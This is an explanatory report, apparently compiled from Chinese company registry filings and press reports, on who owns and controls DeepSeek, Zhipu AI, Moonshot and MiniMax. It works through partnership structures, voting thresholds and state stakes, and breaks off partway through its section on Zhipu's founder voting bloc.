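# Who owns and controls China's leading AI developers

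## What does it mean to control a Chinese AI company?

DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, Moonshot AI and MiniMax are Chinese companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Founders, technology groups and investment funds own them, and some of those funds manage state money. Chinese law offers several ways to separate ownership of a company from control over it, and the owners of these companies have used them.

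Liang Wenfeng launched DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, as Griessel recounts in *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (2026). The company is based in Hangzhou, gives its models its own name, and is not publicly listed. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, was founded the same year. Yang Zhilin started it in Beijing after doing AI research at Carnegie Mellon University, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Moonshot is also unlisted, but Kitson's *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (2026) reported that it was aiming to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027.

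Zhipu and MiniMax already trade in Hong Kong, according to 每日经济新闻's 1 December market report, *港股大模型概念股走强 智谱涨超8%* (2026). Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu in Beijing in 2019. Its English name is now Z.AI Co., Ltd., and it makes the GLM models. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) covered the most recent, GLM-5.4, in November. Yan Junjie founded MiniMax in Shanghai, and the company names its language models after itself.

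### Companies, partnerships and the registry

Young Chinese firms are usually limited liability companies, as is DeepSeek's operating company. The *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), passed by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, took effect in July 2024. It allows a limited liability company to have between one and 50 shareholders, each of whom risks only what they have promised to contribute. The total promised is the company's registered capital, which shareholders normally have five years to contribute.

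Zhipu is a joint stock company, a form that divides capital into shares and suits firms that want to list. A company's registered capital helps show what proportion each shareholder holds, but it is close to useless for judging what the company is worth. Z.AI's *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), its monthly return to the Hong Kong exchange, shows 263,059,605 H shares, the class that trades in Hong Kong, and 224,528,485 unlisted shares. At a par value of 0.1 yuan each, these make up a registered capital of about 48.8 million yuan. China Money Network put the company's market value at $66 billion in September.

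The NPC Standing Committee's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Partnerships* (2006) governs limited partnerships, which are legally distinct from companies. A limited partnership has two to 50 partners. At least one must be a general partner, who manages the partnership and has unlimited liability for its debts. The limited partners supply capital, can lose no more than they subscribed, and may not manage or represent the partnership. To avoid unlimited personal liability, a founder can own a small company that serves as the general partner. State-owned enterprises and listed companies may not be general partners, so when they invest their own money in a partnership, they do so as limited partners.

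Partnerships also get around the cap on shareholders, because a partnership with dozens of backers counts as one shareholder in the company below it.

Anyone can look up these entities on the official registry, the National Enterprise Credit Information Publicity System. Many people instead use Qichacha or Tianyancha, commercial services that collect the same filings and map the ownership links between companies. The filings list each shareholder of a limited liability company, or each limited partner of a limited partnership, and the capital each has subscribed. The law requires a joint stock company to name only its founding shareholders, called promoters, so Zhipu's stock exchange documents are a better guide to its current owners than its registry entry.

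Calculating someone's total stake in a company means multiplying the percentages along each chain of ownership and adding the results. Exovera's *DEEPSEEK (深度求索)* (2025), a profile from January 2025, reports that Liang held 1% of DeepSeek directly and that a partnership called Ningbo Cheng'en held the other 99%. Liang held 50.1% of Cheng'en, a second partnership called Ningbo Chengxin held 49.8%, and a small company held 0.1%. Liang therefore had 1% plus 50.1% of 99%, or 50.6%, before counting his share of Chengxin, where he was a partner alongside several colleagues. Barboza (2025), in *The Essential Database of Chinese Companies*, used the same kind of filings and put Liang's total at 84%, which implies that he held roughly two thirds of Chengxin. Two funding rounds in 2026 have since changed these percentages.

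What comes out of this sum is an economic interest. Votes need a separate count.

### What a given share of the votes can do

In a limited liability company, shareholders vote in proportion to their share of the capital, unless the articles of association (the company's own rulebook) provide otherwise. Under the Company Law, an ordinary resolution, such as one to elect or remove a director or to pay out profits, needs more than half of all the votes. A resolution to amend the articles, raise or cut the registered capital, merge, split, or dissolve the company, or change its legal form needs at least two thirds.

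The two-thirds threshold gives a veto to any investor with more than one third of the votes. If an investor with 34% votes no, the remaining 66% is too little to pass the resolution. An investor with exactly one third has no veto, because the remaining two thirds are just enough. An investor with a veto can block a funding round, since new money from new shareholders normally raises the registered capital. It can also block the conversion into a joint stock company that usually comes before a mainland company's listing. However, it cannot elect a director with its votes alone.

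Joint stock companies use the same fractions, but of the votes present at the meeting, so a modest block can carry a vote when many holders stay away. On 13 November 2026 Zhipu's shareholders voted on the group's related-party transactions (its dealings with connected people and firms) for the first nine months of the year. Z.AI's *于2026年11月13日举行之临时股东会投票表决结果* (2026) reports that holders of 39.6% of the shares had to abstain because they had a connection to those dealings. About 141.9 million of the remaining shares, fewer than half, were voted. The resolution passed with 99.99% of those votes, but 71 million, or 14.6% of all the shares in issue, would have been enough.

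All of this applies to companies formed in mainland China. MiniMax's listed company, however, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands and has weighted voting rights, meaning that one class of its shares carries more votes per share than the other. The "-W" after its name on the exchange indicates this structure.

### How 1% of the money can cast all of the votes

In a hypothetical example, a developer is a limited liability company whose shareholders vote in proportion to the capital they contribute. Its founder owns 15% directly, a limited partnership owns 40%, and other shareholders own 45%. Outside investors contributed 99% of the partnership's capital as limited partners, and the founder contributed 1% as the general partner.

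When the developer's shareholders vote, the partnership is a single shareholder with 40% of the votes, and its general partner decides how to cast them. The founder's 1% of the partnership is worth only 0.4% of the developer. If the partnership shares its profits in line with capital, the position is this:

| Holder | Economic interest | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | 15.4% | 55% |
| Investors in the partnership | 39.6% | 0% |
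| Other shareholders | 45% | 45% |

With 55% of the votes, the founder can appoint the board and pass every ordinary resolution. Major resolutions need nearly 12 percentage points more from the other shareholders, who can block them by voting together. The investors in the partnership have given up the most power, because they could have blocked every major resolution if they had held their 39.6% directly.

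Under the Partnership Law, a limited partner may still read the audited accounts, make suggestions, take part in deciding whether a general partner joins or leaves, and sue if the managing partner neglects its duties. Certain acts, including disposing of the partnership's property rights, need every partner's consent unless the partnership agreement provides otherwise. A limited partner's power therefore depends heavily on that agreement, which outsiders can rarely read.

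DeepSeek has an arrangement of this kind. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, found from Qichacha's records that its 31 latest investors entered through a partnership, and that Liang owns 99% of the company that serves as the general partner.

### Power that does not come from votes

China's Company Law defines an "actual controller" as anyone able to direct a company in practice, whether through an investment, a contract or some other arrangement. The definition sets no percentage and doesn't imply that every company has an actual controller. The law separately defines a controlling shareholder as someone who holds more than 50% of the capital, or who holds less but has enough votes to materially influence resolutions.

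Votes are one source of power over a company. The others are board seats and vetoes, contracts, money or computing that the company depends on, and the authority of the state and the Communist Party.

A company's board decides its business plans and appoints or dismisses its manager. Each director has one vote, and a resolution needs more than half of all the directors. Shareholders elect and remove directors by ordinary resolution, so control of the board normally follows shareholders' voting power, unless the articles or a contract reserve a seat for a particular investor or require that investor's consent for certain decisions, such as issuing new shares. The consent right matters more than the seat, because a lone director without a veto is kept informed but cannot block a decision. Zhipu's board in November 2026 had three executive directors, three non-executives and three independents,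 so no group alone had the five votes needed to pass a resolution. The state can also hold such rights through a special management share, a stake of about 1% that brings a board seat or a veto.

Contracts can also concentrate control among shareholders who each own only a small stake. Under an acting-in-concert agreement, several shareholders promise to vote the same way, so five holdings of 8% become a voting block of 40%. In a variable interest entity (VIE) structure, an offshore company controls a mainland one through contracts, without owning its shares.

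Suppliers and funders can also influence a developer that depends on them, though this influence is harder to identify. China Money Network reported that demand for Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, released in July 2026, strained the company's computing capacity. A developer short of capacity has reason to listen to anyone who can supply more chips or might invest in its next funding round, even if they own no shares. Alibaba and Tencent, which both run large cloud businesses, are among Moonshot's investors, so they could have influence both as shareholders and as suppliers. But the influence that comes from a shortage lasts only until the shortage ends or the developer finds another supplier.

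The Chinese state can exercise authority over a company without owning shares in it. Moonshot used to have an overseas holding company at the top of its corporate structure, and The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* describes how it unwound that structure. According to China Money Network, the company had to move its legal home onshore to meet regulators' conditions for a listing. Shareholders could not have waived that requirement by majority vote. The Party's position has a separate legal basis in the Company Law, which provides for Party organisations in companies and requires each company to provide the conditions they need for their activities.

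### What the registry leaves out

Barboza calls China's corporate ownership records some of the most detailed in the world, but also runs WireScreen, a firm that sells a database built on them, and so has a commercial interest in praising them. Exovera examined DeepSeek's filings and found the affiliations of the company's founders and investors complex and hard to trace from public information. The two judgements are largely compatible, because individual entries are precise but hard to connect.

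A company that fails to publish truthful information faces a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 in serious cases, which is a small sum for a business that raises billions. Companies have a stronger reason to keep their entries accurate, because nobody can enforce an unregistered change of shareholder against a third party acting in good faith.

A company's registry entry, even if accurate, does not show how much investors paid for their shares. *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (IT之家, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's registered capital in the official registry rose from 16.45 million to 19.92 million yuan in November 2026. The same article cites people with knowledge of the deal who put the money raised at between 100 billion and 105.5 billion yuan. The registry also omits the owners of offshore shareholders. If an offshore company holds shares in a mainland one, the entry names the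 offshore company, but the owners further up have to be identified from a prospectus or a foreign register.

The lack of public information about side agreements is a more serious gap for anyone interested in control. Neither shareholder agreements nor the articles of association are on the Company Law's list of what the authorities and the company must publish. A reader can see that a fund holds 5% of a company, but not whether it also holds a veto. Prospectuses fill much of this gap for Zhipu and MiniMax, but Moonshot has filed its listing application confidentially and DeepSeek has published no prospectus.

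The shareholder named in the registry may also be a nominee, a person who holds a stake on behalf of someone else. The law prohibits nominee holdings of a listed company's stock when they violate other laws or regulations, but it has no equivalent rule for unlisted companies. The person named at the end of an ownership chain may therefore not be the one who benefits.

Informal instructions from an official, a large customer or a founder without a formal post leave no filing. In January 2025, DeepSeek's legal representative, the person whose signature binds the company, was Pei Tian, who was also its executive director and general manager. Exovera lists Liang only as founder. Anyone relying on the offices listed in the registry would have wrongly identified Pei, rather than Liang, as the person in control.

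## Who controls DeepSeek?

Liang Wenfeng controls DeepSeek. Two funding rounds in 2026 reportedly raised about 156.5 billion yuan (some $23 billion), and registry entries made afterward show that he still holds roughly two thirds of the company's value and nearly all of its votes. Outside investors own about a quarter of the company. They all hold their shares through partnerships that Liang runs, except for a state fund that owns 0.39% directly.

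The percentages come from the registry, but the sums of money and the contract terms come mostly from reporters' unnamed sources. DeepSeek had disclosed neither for the second round when Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) appeared in late November.

### Did High-Flyer ever own DeepSeek?

High-Flyer, whose profits paid for DeepSeek, is a quantitative hedge fund manager, meaning it trades on the output of computer models. Exovera traces High-Flyer's work on automated trading to 2008 and its first trade with deep learning to October 2016. The main High-Flyer companies date from 2015 and 2016, and Liang is their actual controller. According to 虎嗅's *DeepSeek首轮融资500亿元，梁文锋个人出资200亿元* (2026), High-Flyer is thought to manage more than 70 billion yuan and to earn about 5 billion a year. It also supplied the stockpile of graphics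 chips that DeepSeek used for its early research.

Liang long saw no need for investors, saying that DeepSeek was short of advanced chips, not money. According to 虎嗅, that changed after large technology companies began offering DeepSeek's researchers packages worth tens of millions of yuan in the second half of 2025, when DeepSeek had no mature share-option scheme with which to compete. 虎嗅 says DeepSeek was also moving its V4 model from Nvidia's software to Huawei's, at a cost of more than $500 million for a single training run. That is most of a year's reported profit at High-Flyer.

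In January 2025, the registry listed no High-Flyer company as a shareholder in DeepSeek's operating company, or as a partner in Ningbo Cheng'en, the partnership that then held 99% of the operating company. These records don't support calling High-Flyer the parent of DeepSeek, as reporters often do, including Liu in *DeepSeek Founder Injects Own Funds to Lift Chinese AI Firm's Registered Capital*.

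The percentages in one list in Exovera's profile only fit together as Liang's own shareholdings, although the list puts them under the name of the High-Flyer group and so seems to make High-Flyer the parent. The list includes 84.29% of DeepSeek, and 68.21% each of Ningbo Chengxin and Ningbo Chengpu, which together held 49.9% of Cheng'en. Liang held the other 50.1% of Cheng'en in his own name. With 68.21% of the 49.9% added, his share of Cheng'en was 84.1%. Cheng'en's 99% stake in DeepSeek and his direct 1% then give him 84.3% of DeepSeek.

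High-Flyer and DeepSeek were therefore sister businesses under one controller. They also shared some minority owners. Zheng Dawei, a managing director at High-Flyer, and Chen Zhe, its chief strategy officer, were partners in Chengxin. High-Flyer's clients own interests in its funds, but these interests give them no claim on DeepSeek.

High-Flyer may have owned DeepSeek for roughly its first two weeks. DeepSeek's operating company dates from 17 July 2023 and Cheng'en only from 31 July, so Cheng'en cannot have been the first shareholder. Exovera cites a report that a High-Flyer company, Ningbo High-Flyer Investment Management, established DeepSeek.

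### Who votes Cheng'en's shares

Cheng'en, a limited partnership, still holds almost half of DeepSeek's capital. Exovera lists Ningbo Chengpu, a small consulting company, as Cheng'en's representative. Only a general partner may represent a limited partnership, so Chengpu must be a general partner, although it contributed 0.1% of Cheng'en's capital. If the 68.21% of Chengpu is Liang's, as the arithmetic suggests, he had more than the two thirds normally needed to pass a major resolution there.

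These records date from January 2025. The economic shares inside Cheng'en probably haven't changed since, because IT之家 put Liang's combined direct and indirect stake in DeepSeek at 67.42% in November 2026, which is exactly what he would have if he still held 84.1% of Cheng'en. This doesn't directly show whether the general partner has changed, but a founder who had lost that position is unlikely to have raised money on the terms described below.

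Liang's hedge fund business had used the same design. Ningbo High-Flyer Investment Management put up 1% of High-Flyer's main trading partnership and managed it, while another partnership put up 99%.

### April 2026: a veto in Liang's own name

In April DeepSeek raised its registered capital from 10 million to 15 million yuan, and Liu reports that Liang subscribed the whole increase. His direct holding rose from 100,000 yuan to 5.1 million, or 34% of the total. Cheng'en's holding stayed at 9.9 million yuan, so its share fell to 66%.

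Liang already controlled both holdings, so the change did not increase his total votes. It did protect him against losing control of Cheng'en, for instance in a dispute with its other partners. A direct stake of 34% is the smallest whole percentage that carries a veto over major resolutions, though it is not on record whether Liang chose it for that reason.

His economic interest also rose, to 89.5% (34% plus 84.1% of 66%). Liu's article gives it as 84.3% after the increase, and DoNews' *DeepSeek融资500亿* repeated 84.29% in June. Both seem to have used the figure from before April. The increase diluted the other partners behind Cheng'en, whose combined interest fell from 15.7% to 10.5%. The registry does not show what Liang paid for his new shares or whether his colleagues received anything in return.

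### The first outside money

DeepSeek's first funding round was apparently settled by 16 June. *DeepSeek首轮融资或落地 梁文锋个人出资约200亿元* (徐 and 敖, 2026) lists the contributions, based on figures from several investment firms. Liang was the largest contributor, with about 20 billion yuan of his own money. The technology group Tencent put in about 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL, with its affiliated fund Puquan, about 5 billion. NetEase, JD.com and the investment firms Monolith and IDG Capital put in about 3 billion each, and two smaller firms, Loyal Valley and Shixiang, about 1.5 billion each. The state-backed National AI Industry Investment Fund added roughly 980 million, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026). The total is about 51 billion yuan.

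The terms were harsh for investors of this size. According to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information, everyone except the national fund had to put their money into an entity held by Liang, give up voting rights, and agree not to sell for five years unless DeepSeek listed sooner. DoNews adds that these investors got no board seats, but does not state whether the national fund got one.

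The deal appeared in the company registry in July. *DeepSeek首轮融资落地* (敖, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's entry listed two new shareholders. Hangzhou Chengli, a partnership formed in mid-May, held about 8.52%, and the national fund held about 0.28%. Chengli's general partner is Hangzhou Chengce, a company 99% owned by Liang. DeepSeek's registered capital rose to 16.45 million yuan.

*How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) cites a source who thought that leading the round would ensure that Liang still steered the company. The registry suggests that he didn't need to lead the round to keep control. After the July change, he and Cheng'en together held 91.2% of the capital, and he could also direct Chengli's votes. But his money met about two fifths of the round's target without giving another investor a claim on the company. There had been speculation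 that the Big Fund, a state fund for the chip industry, would lead the round.

### Where are Liang's 20 billion yuan?

The outside investors' reported contributions to Chengli total 30 billion yuan, and their shares of the partnership in the registry match those contributions. Tencent, with a third of the money, has just over 33%. CATL and Puquan, with a sixth, have about 16.7%, and NetEase and JD.com have about 10% each. These shares leave no room in Chengli for another 20 billion yuan.

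Liang's other holdings, his direct 5.1 million yuan and Cheng'en's 9.9 million, did not change in July and were still the same in November. The outside investors paid about 21,400 yuan for each yuan of registered capital. At that price, 20 billion yuan would have bought Liang about 930,000 yuan of new capital, but no such entry exists.

The April increase is the only one this year in which Liang took up new shares, so his 20 billion yuan may have paid for them. Companies often issue shares for far more than their registered value and book the difference as a capital reserve, which the registry omits. If Liang's 20 billion bought the 5 million yuan of capital he subscribed in April, he paid 4,000 yuan for each yuan of capital, less than a fifth of the price outside investors paid. He may instead have lent the money to DeepSeek, added it to the reserves without taking shares, or promised it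 and not yet paid. DeepSeek's accounts would show which, but for now the only evidence for the 20 billion is what investors and other unnamed sources told reporters.

### The second round

DeepSeek started raising money again in mid-July, the same month the first round appeared in the registry. It originally wanted 50 billion yuan and ended with about 105.5 billion, at a valuation of about 615.5 billion including the new money, according to 刘. Demand was one reason for the increase. According to 智东西, citing The Information, DeepSeek also raised more because the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan over the four months of fundraising, and because it wanted reserves in case an AI bubble burst.

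The vehicle this time was Hangzhou Chengyan, a partnership whose general partner controls it with very little capital. 中华网's *梁文锋股权被稀释！* (2026) dates the partnership to 21 August. Hangzhou Chengce contributed 5,000 of the initial 6,000 yuan in registered capital, or 83.33%. In November, 31 investors joined and total contributions rose to 3.44 billion yuan. 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026) reports that Liang withdrew as a direct partner and that Chengce's share fell to 0.0001%, which is consistent with its original 5,000 yuan. Chengce remained the managing partner, so it directs 17.27% of the votes in DeepSeek with that contribution.

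The new investors, like Chengli's backers, have no vote in the company, 郑 reports. It is unclear whether the five-year lock-up also applies to them, because 智东西, citing The Information, describes it as a term of the first round.

The next table lists the outside investors whose economic interest in DeepSeek is about 0.7% or more, along with the national fund. The first-round amounts come from press reports. The second-round amounts are either published or calculated from each investor's share of Chengyan, using the 10 billion yuan that Tencent paid for 9.5653%. The last column is calculated from the registry.

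| Investor | First round, billion yuan | Second round, billion yuan | Economic interest in DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 10 | 10 | 4.0% |
| CATL and affiliated funds | 5 | 10 | 2.8% |
| Monolith | 3 | 7.5 | 1.9% |
| China Mobile | – | 8 | 1.3% |
| CITIC Securities | – | 8 | 1.3% |
| IDG Capital | 3 | 3.5 | 1.3% |
| NetEase | 3 | 2.5 | 1.1% |
| Loyal Valley | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.9% |
| Shixiang | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.9% |
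| China Life (affiliated fund) | – | 5 | 0.8% |
| JD.com | 3 | – | 0.7% |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 1 | 1 | 0.4% |

The reported total is reasonably consistent with the registry. If 9.5653% of Chengyan cost 10 billion yuan, all of it cost about 104.5 billion, and the national fund's direct investment brings the round to 105.5 billion. At that price DeepSeek would be worth about 606 billion yuan, slightly below the reported valuation.

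The other investors in the second round are investment firms, such as Boyu Capital and CPE Yuanfeng, and companies that might supply DeepSeek or use its models. These companies include the state-owned operator China Telecom, the phone maker Vivo, the appliance maker Midea, the carmaker Geely, the delivery group Meituan, the social network Xiaohongshu and the chip designer GigaDevice.

### Shares and votes after November

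中华网 published the shareholder list as it stood after the 17 November change, when registered capital reached 19.92 million yuan. The capital figures below are calculated from the percentages in that list, and the last column is based on the partnership records.

| Shareholder | Registered capital, million yuan | Share | Who casts the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en | 9.90 | 49.70% | Chengpu, apparently 68% Liang's |
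| Liang Wenfeng | 5.10 | 25.60% | Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengyan | 3.44 | 17.27% | Chengce, 99% Liang's |
| Hangzhou Chengli | 1.40 | 7.04% | Chengce, 99% Liang's |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.08 | 0.39% | The fund |

Liang's economic interest in DeepSeek is 67.4%, calculated as his direct 25.60% plus 84.1% of Cheng'en's 49.70%. IT之家 reached the same figure. Diluting the outdated 84.3% for the two rounds gives about 63.5%, which is too low because it misses the shares Liang added in April. The other partners behind Cheng'en have a 7.9% interest in DeepSeek, and the outside investors have 24.7%.

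If votes follow registered capital, which is the legal default, and Chengpu still runs Cheng'en, Liang directs 99.6% of the votes, all except the national fund's. That share has fallen by less than half a percentage point since April, while his economic interest has fallen by 22 points.

Liang doesn't need the investors' votes, because his own shares and Cheng'en's together make up 75.3%, more than the two thirds needed for major resolutions. Without Cheng'en, he would direct 49.9% of the votes, just short of the majority needed for an ordinary resolution, though he could still veto major ones.

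If the investors held their 24.7% directly, they could not block anything today, but one more round on the scale of November's would lift outside holdings to nearly 38%, above the one third needed for a veto. Direct shareholders also have rights that don't depend on winning a vote, such as inspecting the company's accounts, and holders of a tenth of the votes can call for a shareholders' meeting. Because the investors hold their stakes through partnerships, they have no votes in the company and none of these other rights directly.

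### What the investors accepted

Investors had little say over the terms of the second round. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) cites a person familiar with the deal who said that some contributors sought better terms through the fund managers and found almost nothing was negotiable. DeepSeek gave participants little information about itself. It also screened the investors behind the funds. One investor that several fund managers wanted to bring in dropped out after DeepSeek rejected its name on a submitted list.

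DeepSeek wanted industrial investors whose businesses fitted with its own, but some of them had to invest through an investment firm's fund, as limited partners in the fund, which then became a limited partner in Chengyan. According to 杨, Monolith's fund alone includes money from 13 listed companies, among them the video site Bilibili, the drinks chain Mixue and the miner Zijin. Each of these companies is two partnerships away from DeepSeek, with limited rights against Monolith's fund, which itself has limited rights against Chengyan.

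Investors still offered money faster than DeepSeek could allocate it. First-round investors had priority for new allocations, and Monolith, IDG, Loyal Valley and Shixiang all returned. Many industrial investors cared more about working with DeepSeek than about voting rights, and some of the internet platforms plan joint business with it. Others wanted to support a Chinese model developer. But some prospective investors calculated their expected after-tax return and decided to wait.

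China's Partnership Law gives the investors some recourse. The other partners can expel a general partner for misconduct, or for losses it caused deliberately or through gross negligence, but only if they all agree. Chengyan has 31 limited partners, and any one of them could block Chengce's expulsion because it sided with Liang or hoped to join the next funding round. The partnership agreement, which isn't public, might add grounds for removal or reserve some decisions for the investors.

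DeepSeek may not have had a board for them to join either. In January 2025, Pei Tian was its executive director, a title Chinese companies traditionally gave to a sole director who served in place of a board. Pei was still the legal representative in November 2026, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek增资至约1992万* (2026). DoNews' *梁文锋任职16家企业* (2026), drawing on Tianyancha, links Liang to 16 companies, usually as a shareholder. He can appoint and remove DeepSeek's office-holders, though the registry does not list him as one. Jiang describes him as chief executive.

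Liang told investors at an online meeting in May that DeepSeek wanted to do whatever would make its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else, according to a source who described the meeting to Jiang. Investors who wanted quick revenue were warned, but they had no vote with which to object.

### How much of DeepSeek belongs to the state?

State investors supplied about 2% of the money in DeepSeek's first funding round and 27% in its second, according to figures from The Information relayed by 智东西. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* lists some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the backers. The 27% is the state investors' share of the money raised in the second round, not their stake in DeepSeek.

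According to the registry, entities linked to China Mobile, CITIC Securities, China Life, China Telecom and the investment bank CICC hold 24.9% of Chengyan. A fund linked to SMIC, the state-owned chipmaker, holds another 1.6%. Together with the national fund's second billion, they account for about 27% of the round, so The Information probably counted mostly the same investors.

Those investors' share of Chengyan is worth 4.6% of DeepSeek. Adding the national fund's direct holding of 0.39% brings the identifiable state interest to about 5% of the company's value. The true figure may be higher, since private investment firms can have state money among their own backers. Of the state's interest, only the national fund's direct holding carries votes. The rest is held through Chengyan, a partnership that Liang's company manages.

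杨 reports that at least one state investor stayed out of the second round because its own rules did not allow it to enter such a structure. The national fund also avoided the partnerships, but DeepSeek made an exception for it, letting it hold shares directly in both rounds. The fund's money made up less than 1% of the second round. The size of the investment alone does not explain the exception, since China Mobile put eight times as much, 8 billion yuan, into Chengyan.

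### What could change

DeepSeek is preparing to list on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. It has reportedly hired CITIC Securities to work on the listing, and 郑 cites a reporter at 每日经济新闻 who confirmed this with a person familiar with the matter. CITIC Securities would be both an adviser and an investor, since its investment arm put about 8 billion yuan into Chengyan. 刘 reports that DeepSeek plans to file a prospectus by the end of 2026 and list in 2027. In late September DeepSeek appointed its first chief financial officer, Yan Wentao, formerly of the investment firm Hillhouse. Liang had earlier said that he was in no hurry to list and did not regard it as a goal.

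A stock market listing would reveal more about DeepSeek than it would change who controls it. DeepSeek would have to become a joint stock company with a proper board and publish a prospectus. The prospectus should identify the actual controller and the partners behind Cheng'en, and show how DeepSeek recorded Liang's 20 billion yuan and what business it does with High-Flyer. Public shareholders would have votes, unlike the earlier investors.

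If DeepSeek issued new shares equal to 10% of the enlarged company, Liang would still direct nearly 90% of the votes. If Chengli and Chengyan then handed all their shares to the investors behind them, he would be left with his own shares and Cheng'en's, which together would carry 67.8% of the votes, just above two thirds. To push these two holdings below half, DeepSeek would have to issue new shares equal to about a third of the enlarged company. These figures assume one vote per share and that neither Liang nor Cheng'en sells.

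The five-year lock-up would end if DeepSeek listed, although the Company Law would then bar holders of existing shares from selling for another year. Without a listing, it would run until about the middle of 2031. The first-round investors could then look for a buyer, but they still would not have votes. A limited partner that sells its interest in Chengli passes on only a limited partner's rights, and Chengce continues to vote the shares. Liang would lose control of those votes only if the partnership sold or distributed its DeepSeek shares or replaced its general partner.

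Liang's death would test the structure more than either. He was 41 in October 2026. Because so much of the structure leads back to him, the companies between him and DeepSeek matter. Under the Partnership Law, an individual general partner who dies leaves the partnership, and the heirs can take over the position only if the partnership agreement provides for it or every other partner consents. Chengce and Chengpu are companies, so they would stay in place. Liang's shares in them, and his direct stake in DeepSeek, would pass to his heirs unless the articles of association provide otherwise.

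Control could therefore pass intact to people whom no investor chose, or it could be split up. Without a will, Chinese law generally divides an estate equally among the spouse, children and parents. Three heirs with 33% each of Chengce would have to agree before anyone could direct Chengli and Chengyan. Incapacity would be harder in one respect, because a guardian would have to act for Liang for as long as it lasted. Pei could continue to sign for DeepSeek in the meantime, and a third person, Liang Jian, signed for Chengpu in January 2025. Liang Wenfeng has not made any succession plan public, and the investors who put in more than 130 billion yuan have no vote on his successor.

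## Does the state own Zhipu AI?

State bodies own part of Zhipu, but too little to control it. Funds that invest mostly state money held about 18% of the company just before it listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and new share issues have since cut their stake to about 15%. A group of founders led by Tang Jie and the chairman, Liu Debing, controls about 27% of the votes. The state's interest in Zhipu is roughly three times its interest in DeepSeek, and the funds that hold it can vote.

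The December 2025 percentages below come from Zhipu's prospectus. The November 2026 percentages are the same numbers of shares divided by the 487.6 million then in issue. These holders should still have all those shares because they cannot sell any for a year after the listing, though some may have bought more.

### From Tsinghua to Hong Kong

Tsinghua University was not a shareholder when Zhipu was set up in June 2019 with 10 million yuan of registered capital. Beijing Lianpai, a partnership that Liu runs, held 49.4%, and Tang held 22.0%. Liu and three other co-founders together held 6.0% in their own names. The venture firm CAS Star held 10.7%, and Huakong Technology Transfer held 12.0%.

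Universities often hold their interest in a spin-off through a technology-transfer company, so if Tsinghua has a stake in Zhipu, it most likely holds it through Huakong. The prospectus classifies Huakong as an independent third party. If Huakong has kept all its original shares, it owned 3.0% of Zhipu before the listing and owns 2.5% now.

A shareholder list would not reveal a licence from Tsinghua, but it does record that Innovation Zhiyuan, a Beijing company, received a 5% stake in Zhipu's first funding round in exchange for intellectual property valued at 20.4 million yuan. Staff ties to the university are easier to document. Zhang Peng, the chief executive, worked at Tsinghua until December 2020, a year and a half after Zhipu was founded, and Liu was once a senior engineer there. Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised Zhipu on its listing, described the company as having deep roots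 in the university.

Zhipu first prepared to list on the mainland. *Zhipu AI becomes first of China's 'AI Six' to pursue IPO*, by Chang and Li, reports that it signed an agreement with the investment bank CICC on 31 March 2025 for the coaching that Chinese regulators require. Three months later it applied to list in Hong Kong. It sold 37.42 million new shares at HK$116.20 each, according to Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). It had still not listed on the mainland by the end of November 2026, when its monthly return showed only Hong Kong shares and unlisted ones.

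### How the founders control a third of the votes, or less

Liu, Tang, three other co-founders and three partnerships have an acting-in-concert agreement, so they vote as a bloc. The prospectus names all eight as the controlling shareholders.

| Member of the group | Who casts the votes | December 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huihui (employee partnership) | Liu | 9.80% | 8.10% |
| Beijing Lianpai | Liu | 8.45% | 6.98% |
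| Zhideng (employee partnership) | Liu | 6.75% | 5.58% |
| Liu Debing | Liu | 0.23% | 0.19% |
| Tang Jie | Tang | 6.66% | 5.50% |
| Three other co-founders | Themselves | 1.13% | 0.94% |
| Whole group | | 33.03% | 27.29% |

Liu contributes about three quarters of these votes, because he is the general partner of all three partnerships. His economic interest is much smaller. It came to about 14% of Zhipu before the listing, if he still owned the 92.7% of Beijing Lianpai that he had at the founding. Tang owns his shares outright. The split of votes doesn't settle which of the two makes the final decision, since an agreement of this kind can give that power to any member.

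The founders' position depends most on the employee partnerships. Huihui had 426 limited partners, all current or former staff, and Zhideng had 25. Between August 2021 and December 2025, their combined stake rose from 12.0% to 16.6% as the company grew much larger, while Tang's fell from 22.0% to 6.7%. If the partnerships had stayed at their original size, the group would have held only about 22% at the end of 2025. Rewarding employees with shares therefore also kept votes with the chairman.

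Outside investment has still diluted the block. Chang and Li put it at 36.96% in April 2025, enough to veto any major resolution. That May, Zhipu issued new shares, mostly to state-linked funds, which reduced the block to just below one third.

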